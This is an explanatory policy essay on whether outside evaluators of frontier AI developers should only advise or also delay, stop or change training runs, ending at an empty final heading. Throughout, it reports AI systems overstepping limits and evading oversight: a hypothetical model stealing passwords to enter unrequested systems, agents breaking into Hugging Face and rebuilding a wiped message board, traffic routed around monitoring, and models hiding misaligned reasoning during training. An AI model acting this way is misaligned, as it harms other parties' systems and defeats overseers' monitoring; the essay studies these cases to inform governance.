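# Advice or Intervention: How Much Power Outside Overseers of Frontier AI Developers Should Have

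## What outside overseers of AI developers do, from observing to ordering

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. An outside overseer is a person or organization that examines such a company's conduct but is not owned or governed by it, such as a nonprofit evaluator, an auditing firm, a government institute or a regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The pledge does not settle what an evaluator may do after finding a problem. One view is that overseers should examine, report and advise, and the company should decide what to do. Another is that overseers should also be able to delay, stop or change what the company does.

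In an invented case, a company is seven weeks into a fourteen-week training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. An outside assessor who works on-site tests a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through) and reads the logs of its practice tasks. In 40 of 1,000 logs, she finds that the model was told to repair one program but took passwords from other files and used them to open systems that nobody had asked it to touch. The company wants to continue the run. Its engineers accept her count, but they expect a later stage of training to remove the habit, and a halt would leave very expensive hardware idle. The assessor thinks later training may only teach the model to hide the habit.

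### Seven levels of authority

If the assessor may only observe, she keeps testing checkpoints and records what she learns, but does not report it. Her presence may still change how staff behave, though not always for the better. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the assessor cannot see.

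At the next step up, the assessor reports the 40 logs to the company in private. Without an agreed reporting route, the finding can stay with the team whose work she is criticising. Charnock and colleagues would send it to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if the concern is serious or unresolved, and in grave cases to a government body. Even that last step gives the assessor no power of her own, though the recipient may have some.

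Publication shows the finding to customers, investors, legislators and rivals. It can range from a bare notice that a review took place to a detailed report with the evidence. Its value depends on who has editorial control, the final say over what the report publishes. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to keep that control, with a narrow right for the developer to remove sensitive material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Actual terms can be more awkward, such as those that Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, accepted at OpenAI in November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Under such a rule, the invented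 assessor could cite her logs, subject to redaction, but not an engineer's remark to her that the team had noticed the password problem a month earlier.

She might also recommend that the company pause the run, repair the practice tasks that reward the habit, and resume from an earlier checkpoint. A recommendation alone adds little to a published finding. A duty to respond adds more, because the company must then answer publicly with reasons, although it need not comply and can continue training immediately. Charnock and colleagues ask developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, on what timetable, and why they decline the rest. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, would also have the record name anyone who overrides a warning.

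If she has the power to delay, she can pause the run for, say, thirty days. After that, the company may resume it even if she is not satisfied.

A power to stop has no such expiry, so the run stays halted until she, or the body she answers to, releases it. With a power to reverse, she could also make the company discard some weeks of training and return to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared. The scope of the power matters as much as its strength. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Continuing a run is not on the list, so their supervisor could not halt the run in the invented case unless the model's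 excursions counted as leaving the sandbox.

At the highest level of power, the overseer can order changes to a training run, such as removing certain practice tasks or adding a monitor, and have it resume on her terms. This requires more of her than halting the run, because she has to know how to fix the problem as well as be right that there is one. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the Roman tribunes, who could forbid actions but not direct them. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would give public officials wider power, including the power to require modifications to a system.

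### Where advice ends

An assessor's role is advisory as long as the company can hear her out, disagree, and carry on. The company may lose customers if her findings are published, and a duty to respond may embarrass it, but it still makes the decision. If the assessor can order the company to stop, the decision is no longer the company's and her role is no longer advisory.

Whether a delay counts as advice or intervention is disputed. One can argue that it is advice, because the company still makes the final decision and the assessor has only given the board time to meet or other people time to read her report. But the company cannot train during a thirty-day delay, and if a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime, ending the delay will not undo the company's loss. An assessor who can renew the delay can, in effect, stop training indefinitely. Wills lists delaying a product launch,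 along with requiring changes to business practices, as part of a supervisor's discretion to act.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a paper about supervising AI systems rather than companies, uses a definition of control from research on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In that research, oversight means watching over what others do without doing it oneself.

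By that test, a power to delay is control because it constrains the developer, so it belongs on the interventionist side. But the line between the two sides isn't always clear. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to publish a rule about which checks must be complete before the next large step, and to set no deadline for the reviewers. If that rule were binding, a reviewer with no power to order anything could hold up a company just by being slow.

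### Access and authority

The hypothetical assessor found the habit because she had enough access to test a half-trained model and read its logs. Access is what an overseer may see, test and ask, while authority is what it can make the developer do. An overseer can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

At Anthropic, outside evaluators' access is well ahead of their authority to intervene. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. In the same month, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had yet described who outside the company could stop anything.

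The opposite arrangement, in which an overseer can give orders but observes little, is hard to find among AI developers. A ministry might have the statutory power to halt any training run but learn about runs only from press releases. It would have done nothing about the passwords because it would not have known about them. In a similar case from aviation, the American regulator could ground unsafe aircraft but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

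Overseers can have broad access to a developer's systems but less access to its staff. OpenAI's terms of November 2026 offer its four outside assessors access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the like, depending on what each evaluation needs. But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors'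 teams, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Access also includes time with the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An independent evaluation often needs at least twenty, according to the voluntary standard SecureBio reports against.

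Where no law requires developers to give overseers access, developers decide whether to grant it, which gives them power over the overseers. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes whoever controls access as having a de facto veto over the scrutiny.

### The decisions at stake

An overseer's authority, whatever its level, applies to particular development decisions. Five recur in the literature:

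- Starting a run. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that outsiders could inform this choice by studying smaller, similar models or by inspecting the training data.
- Continuing it, which is the choice in the invented case.
- Internal use. Developers put models to work on their own code and research before selling them, or without ever selling them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend, that tries to poison its successor.
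- Safeguards, such as the monitors that watch AI agents and the permissions that confine them. In a METR pilot at Anthropic, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and routed it around the monitoring entirely.
- Release to the public, with any later restriction or recall.

Release is the easiest of these to review because the model is finished, the company has a date in mind, and an outsider can test the model remotely, without meeting the staff or having direct access to the infrastructure. Most outside testing has taken this form.

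A release review is also often the latest check. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor. By then the company may have used the model internally for some time, and a model meant only for internal use may never get a release review. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that this incident arose much earlier in development than any final test.

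Waiting for the finished model could also make the disagreement in the invented case harder to settle. Charnock and colleagues report that covert pursuit of a misaligned goal can increase during training and then become harder to see, because the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocuously. They also cite measurements on OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, which voiced awareness of being evaluated 2% of the time at the start of one stretch of training and over 20% by the end. A clean result on the finished model could therefore mean either that the habit is gone, as the engineers expect, or that the model has learned when not to show it. Someone who had watched the checkpoints would be better able to tell which.

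### Who the overseers are

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio do much of the testing. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies. NPR reports that METR also discloses an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. Commercial firms do some of the testing too. The consultancy Accenture supplies embedded evaluators to Anthropic and, under a separate business relationship, promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses.

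Government institutes examine models with public funding and official standing. Britain set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, in 2023 with £100 million. Unless a statute also gives it the power to issue orders, such an institute is a well-connected adviser.

A regulator has legal authority. Wills proposes a form of regulation borrowed from banking, called supervision, in which officials can read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees, then decide how to respond to what they learn, from giving informal guidance to revoking a licence. For AI, a law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training above a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Existing rules provide for outside scrutiny, which is less than requiring developers to stop when an overseer objects. Charnock and colleagues cite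 an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, and a European code of practice whose signatories commit to having independent evaluators test their models.

A company's own board can do everything the invented assessor might want to do, but it is not an outside overseer, because it governs the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not outside overseers either, because they are part of their companies' governance, even where their members hold no job there. The assessor can take her 40 logs to such bodies if the engineers will not listen.

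### What divides the two sides

Those who would limit the assessor to reporting and those who would let her halt the training run disagree on three factual questions. The first is whether the company would have changed course on the finding alone. If developers generally act on what outsiders show them, the power to halt a run adds little, and if they do not, a duty to respond produces only paperwork. The second is whether she is more likely than the engineers to be right about what later training will do. She knows the model less well than they do, but has less at stake in finishing it. The third is how the power would affect her access and her judgment. A company might never have shown the logs to someone who could halt the run, and an assessor with that power might be too cautious to use it on the evidence of 40 logs in 1,000.

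The remaining question is about legitimacy, and counting past cases will not answer it. People outside the company bear much of the harm if the model causes any, and they also lose out if an overcautious assessor keeps a useful model from them. They chose neither the assessor nor the company's directors. In a polity, a community that makes binding decisions for its members through shared institutions, an accepted procedure settles who may advise and who may decide. A frontier developer is not obviously such a community, and it is unclear whether its own staff and directors or the public should deliberate about the run.

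## The case for review and advice only

Most of the proposals that developers, evaluators and the White House made between June and September 2026 let outsiders examine and report but leave the decisions to the company. Some of the proposals' supporters think the company should decide. Others might give outsiders more power later but want reviews to start now.

### What supporters have proposed

The September pledges began with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first step is to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess" whether models are misaligned. None of those tasks gives an evaluator a say in the company's decisions. Two other passages make his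 position less clear. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe "and for third party evaluators to confirm this", which leaves open whether a company must wait for the confirmation. He also cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and bank supervisors can order changes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer, according to thezvi. He also backed a federal framework of common safety requirements, according to The Free Press Journal's *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'*, and said OpenAI had begun writing detailed "safety cases" (arguments that a step is safe enough to take) before major training runs.

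Six days after Altman's pledge, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their open letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
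- Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
- The developer cannot retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing, and evaluators have funding that would survive a quarrel.
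- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The letter does not mention any power to delay or stop a development decision, or any duty to respond. An evaluator could take an alarming result straight to the directors, but the letter does not specify what the directors would then have to do. The signatories do say that the list isn't comprehensive.

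Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the evaluator the narrower task of verifying or falsifying the developer's own safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, by which it means a model undermining the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests find no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Fixing the claims in advance matters because a developer could otherwise choose easy ones.

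This design separates the finding from the decision. Suppose the company in the invented case had claimed that its practice tasks do not reward the model for going beyond its instructions. The assessor's 40 logs would be evidence against that claim. She could report the claim as false or unproven without taking a position on whether the training run should continue.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law is the most explicit about authority. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reprints it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, with a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI's role would be to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The developer would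 still decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and how it responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A review can therefore be required by law even if its recommendations are not binding.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is entirely voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of its four layers. Each company sets up internal controls, assigns an internal team to check them, works "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they operate as intended, and designates an independent board committee to receive the reports. That committee is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated",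 so the company's own directors have the authority to get problems fixed. The clause on the outside auditor does not mention publication or any power to halt work. The signatories also did not establish a common government-appointed auditor or agree on a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

### Knowledge and responsibility

The engineers in the invented case, unlike the assessor, have trained earlier models and seen what the later stages did to them. Access narrows this gap but may not close it, partly because there is so much to read. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on-site over three visits, according to Mother Jones, and "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment the team rated well below that of human researchers. An outsider in that position can point out things the company missed, but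 is less well placed to overrule people who have worked on the system for years.

Supporters also want the company to stay answerable for what it builds. The Accord's signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". If an assessor could approve or forbid the next stage of training, the company could cite that approval after an accident, even though the assessor would have much less to lose. When the assessor can only advise, the company remains to blame for its decision. OpenAI's blueprint pairs the freedom to release with liability for severe harms and rejects "blanket safe harbors".

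That pairing is only as strong as the liability. Khan points out that the blueprint states liability as a principle without specifying the standard of care, who could sue, or whether compliance with the framework would count as a defence. She adds that liability does not undo a catastrophe. The argument from responsibility is therefore strongest for harms that a company could survive and pay for, and weaker for the extreme harms that lead people to want overseers.

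### Reviewing one's own work

Suppose the assessor could order changes, and she has the company remove the practice tasks that she thinks reward the password habit. Three weeks later, she tests a new checkpoint. If the habit has returned in a subtler form, she has to report that her own remedy failed. If the results are ambiguous, she has a reason to interpret them favorably. Financial auditors stay out of their clients' management decisions to avoid having to judge their own work.

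A reviewer can end up in the same position without formal power, by helping the developer. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the inner workings of models. It will help debug training runs and improve alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work.

The argument is strongest against a power to order changes. It is weaker against a power only to stop a run, because an assessor who does only that has not designed anything. She would still be implicated if she lifted the halt, because she would in effect be vouching for the run that followed. The argument is also only against one person doing both jobs, so it is no reason to keep the power from somebody else.

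### What staff will tell an adviser

In the invented example, an engineer told the assessor that his team already knew about the password problem. He might say this to an assessor who can do no more than write a critical paragraph, but he has more reason to keep quiet if the remark could get his colleagues' run stopped. Such remarks are valuable because employees, as Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio, "help you find your blind spots".

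But an engineer might fear his employer as well as the assessor's power. Thezvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, and sees a possible chilling effect. Limiting the assessor to advice would not remove the fear of being fired, and her published report could still embarrass a team badly. Taking away her power to stop work would probably make staff somewhat more candid with her, but protecting them from their own managers could matter more.

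### Tests that are too immature for a veto

The developers and evaluators who design the tests acknowledge their limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so the company relies on proxies. These proxies can mislead in unexpected directions. In a recent OpenAI study, models that scored high on "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although a model that recognises a test might be expected to behave better during it. Anyone who halted one of those models because of its test score could have overestimated the danger. The tests were still informative, because models that did better on them also tended to do better in real use.

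This result suggests why weak tests might suit an adviser better than an overseer with a veto. If a test ranks models correctly, an adviser can use it to tell the company that a checkpoint is worse than the last one and that the company should find out why. An overseer with a veto has to set a threshold for what is unacceptable, and a test can rank models correctly while providing little evidence about where that threshold should be.

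Different evaluators might also draw the line in different places. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that few organizations can do rigorous assessments and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. The forum has an interest in saying so, but people outside the industry report similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute has called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to inspect huge volumes of agent activity "are not foolproof" and need evaluation themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about behaviour outside the test's setting.

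The company, however, decides with the same poor tests, and if they cannot justify a halt, they can hardly justify confidence in going ahead. Immature testing therefore favours an advisory role only when combined with a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. A mistaken warning leads to some meetings and an awkward public reply, while a mistaken halt leaves very expensive hardware idle. A danger that the tests miss goes ahead under either arrangement, but if the overseer had a veto and did not use it, the public may take this as a clearance that the science cannot support. Someone who thinks missed dangers are far worse than idle hardware will not find this persuasive, because a veto would at least stop the dangers that the tests do catch.

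### Letting others act, and starting now

An overseer who can only publish still informs people who have their own powers. Customers can cancel contracts, courts can award damages, and legislators can change the law. Employees who learn what their company dismissed can object or leave. They all act under existing rules, and none has to accept the overseer's judgment as final, since other experts can check her evidence first. In its blueprint, OpenAI similarly prefers many sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan criticizes the design but accepts that preventing a lone government censor from standing between a company and a release is a legitimate liberal value.

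There is some sign of this. Boise State Public Radio credits outside evaluators with raising public awareness of the risks. It also reports that a recent account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development has added to calls for regulation.

All of this depends on the assessor being free to publish. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control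 their conclusions and what they publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports and only redacts confidential information. But the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk.

The last argument is that voluntary review can start sooner than mandatory oversight. Altman said that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before giving the public more confidence in its work. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November, about nine weeks after his pledge. Legislation can take far longer to have any effect. Khan cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. A mandatory regime for frontier AI would need similar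 definitions, as well as measurements and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

A company can narrow access as quickly as it can grant it, and OpenAI's November agreements gave much less access than an employee has. Even so, a few months of partial access during a fast-moving year may teach evaluators and legislators things they would otherwise have to guess at when writing a law.

### Right in principle, or right for now

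Some of these arguments would weaken or disappear as the field matures. Better tests would make it harder to argue that the field is too immature, and a working statute would remove the need to begin without one. The arguments about responsibility, self-review and candour would still apply after both changes, so anyone who relies on them is defending advice as a permanent role.

OpenAI's blueprint leans toward review and advice only, because its objection to a single gatekeeper does not depend on how good the gatekeeper's tests are. It does not rule out a larger role, since it also says that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer. The Trump administration's preference is broader. On the day of the signing, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised working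 with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Others describe the present arrangements as a beginning but differ on what should follow. The Accord's signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Those steps are controls and audits, so such a law would force a company to hire an auditor without giving the auditor any more authority over a training run. The Evaluator Forum's signatories also want their conditions codified and enforced, and they call embedding a complement to other kinds of oversight. Amodei asks governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment, and his next steps are coordinated limits among companies and then among countries. Anthropic had already proposed in June that government be able to block releases.

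Apollo calls embedded evaluations "a good first step" and its own principles a minimal starting point. It warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings "carry little weight in actual decisions about frontier development". Apollo itself wants to do this work and has since taken on the role at OpenAI. A company could give findings weight by promising in advance how it would respond to them, so the warning doesn't imply that Apollo wants a veto.

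### Self-regulation with witnesses

A critic could call all this self-regulation with outside observers, and could cite plenty of evidence. Trump himself described the Accord as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, which no truly independent investigation would allow. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports, and the two companies also do other business together of a kind that the Evaluator Forum's first condition rules out.

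Compulsory review would answer part of this complaint, because companies could no longer refuse it. It would not answer Khan's objection to OpenAI's blueprint. She writes that an evaluation that cannot withhold permission is "not really a gate" but in practice a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure requirement. She thinks this is workable for most risks and weakest for catastrophic ones. The deadline makes it weaker still, because a model would be released unreviewed just when CAISI was most overloaded. One of her remedies is to replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which would itself give the evaluator a small power to delay release.

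The reply is that outside assessors matter when other people can act on what they report. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that a state is suing is not simply regulating itself. But ITPro does not connect the suit to any outside assessor's findings, so the suit is better evidence that exposed conduct can have legal consequences than that assessors cause them.

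The suit also came about four months after the break-in. In the hypothetical case, the company has seven weeks of training left, so a court would almost certainly act too late. A report published tomorrow might sway the company's board or frighten a large customer within that time, in which case the assessor would not need the power to halt the run.

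## The case for power to stop or change development

In the invented case, the company might read the assessor's report and carry on training. People who want overseers to have power over development expect this to happen often, even at companies whose staff are honest and worried. A halt immediately costs the company money and delays its work, while most of the people a dangerous model could harm are outside the company.

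### A limit on what the company can lose

Suppose an outside assessor advises a company worth $200 billion to halt a training run. Halting would cost the company $3 billion, and continuing carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to everyone is $10 billion, so a halt that removes the risk is well worth $3 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Even if a court were certain to make it pay, its own expected loss from continuing would be 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, which is less than the cost of halting. The company would therefore have a financial reason to overrule the assessor even if its engineers agreed with her on every number.

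These figures are made up, and directors care about more than their shareholders' money. Still, a lot of money depends on speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that run for years. Thezvi calls liability vital but insufficient on its own, because "the incentives do not line up".

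This is a reason to take the decision away from the party that gains most from going ahead, but a weaker reason to give it to the assessor. Her incentives are skewed against going ahead, because people would blame her for an accident but hardly anyone would thank her for a useful model released on time.

### Slowing down alone

A company that pauses while its rivals continue may fall behind without making the world any safer. Its directors could fully agree with the assessor's report and still think it pointless to pause alone. They might welcome a rule that made every company pause.

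Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 suggests how far a willing company will go by itself. It delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. Yet Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, but for now it is less than a quarter of the minimum the company would like the law to require. Investors did not obviously object to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

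The argument from competition supports a rule that binds every frontier developer at once. It is a much weaker argument for letting an assessor halt a training run at one company, because the halt would give rivals the same advantage as a voluntary pause.

### Harm that comes before the report

If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no later order will get the copies back. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. A warning published after a release may help people defend themselves, but it cannot change the decision.

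Damage can also happen during training and testing. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. The power to stop development would not have helped in May if overseers had understood the traffic no better than the engineers did. The case for that power is stronger in a later episode, when OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using and they built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. An outsider who could delay the restart might first have asked for evidence that the fix worked.

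### Approval the assessor never gave

A company with an assessor on-site can truthfully tell customers and legislators that independent experts examined its training run. Few of them will read far enough to find the 40 logs. If the company can ignore the assessor without consequence, her presence may mainly bring it undeserved trust.

Thezvi has a similar worry about compulsory testing and audits. The major developers already test their models and use outside testers, he writes, but that does not mean the tests have any real effect. He thinks companies could also game the required risk reports, and says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another "for real".

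An overseer who could stop training runs would also lend approval to any run she allowed, but she would share the blame for it, which would give her a reason to refuse.

### Four powers and what they require

To block a release, an overseer needs a finished model, a test, and a standard the model fails. The company can use its hardware for something else while it waits. Reversing a release is harder because customers may have built products on the model, though the company can still withdraw it from its own servers. If the company has published the weights, a recall order affects only the company's own copy.

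Halting a training run requires the overseer to know that the run is happening, to see its checkpoints, and to decide quickly. An agency that took two months to decide would be too late to halt the hypothetical run, which has seven weeks left. The overseer also has to judge a half-trained model whose behaviour may still change. It must specify what would allow the run to resume, or a halt meant to last a fortnight could last indefinitely.

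An overseer who can impose conditions can change a training run without ending it. The overseer does not have to devise a remedy if a regulator has set the conditions in advance, for instance by requiring a specified level of security for the weights of any model above a specified capability. Inspectors would then only need to check whether the company had met the condition, although someone would have to keep checking.

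Limiting the pace of AI-driven AI research means restricting what a company does with a model it already has. To enforce the limit, outsiders need records of which models the company used on which projects. They also have to judge whether a new model is enough of an advance to trigger the limit, and separate research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, even though a single project can do both. The limit has to cover every developer near the frontier, or it will mostly change who is ahead.

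### Anthropic's June framework

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would let the government block releases, a power that OpenAI's blueprint of the same month would not grant. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that he had supported only transparency laws because he feared that rules written too early would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, particularly after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much frontier models could threaten cybersecurity.

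Drawing on aviation, Amodei proposed that a frontier model should have to pass tests before release, just as an aircraft must pass technical tests before it carries passengers. A qualified third party would test the model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. If the government then decided the risk was unacceptable, it could "block or deter" deployment. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to reverse a release.

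The framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used as a rough measure of a training run's size. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the framework would cover a developer only if it also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would each publish a risk report at least every six months, tell the agency about serious incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator.

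The model in the invented case gained access to other people's systems before its training was finished, whereas an aircraft on the assembly line cannot hurt anyone outside the factory. In June, Amodei described a power to block deployment, which would not have stopped that training run. But he allowed that governments might need more aggressive measures if models came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

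### Amodei's November principles

Five months later, Amodei asked for power over training as well. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes what these would involve:

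- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release. They would have to report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
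- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators employee-like access.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds.

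Amodei prefers thresholds of this kind to a cap on computing power but does not propose any values for them, so nobody can say whether the model in the invented case would have crossed one. If it had, its password habit would be evidence that the company's safeguards had not kept up, and a regulator could halt the run.

The waiting period, the most specific of the proposals, is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, although, according to Diario TI, the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. An agency enforcing the wait would need to see that kind of evidence.

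The wait might not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

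Some critics want much stronger restrictions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

Others doubt that Anthropic will lobby for what its chief executive writes. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws. In the November essay, the chief executive instead calls for a federal minimum that states can exceed, and for companies to remain liable for careless harm even when they comply. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, says Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight.

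### ARI's emergency orders

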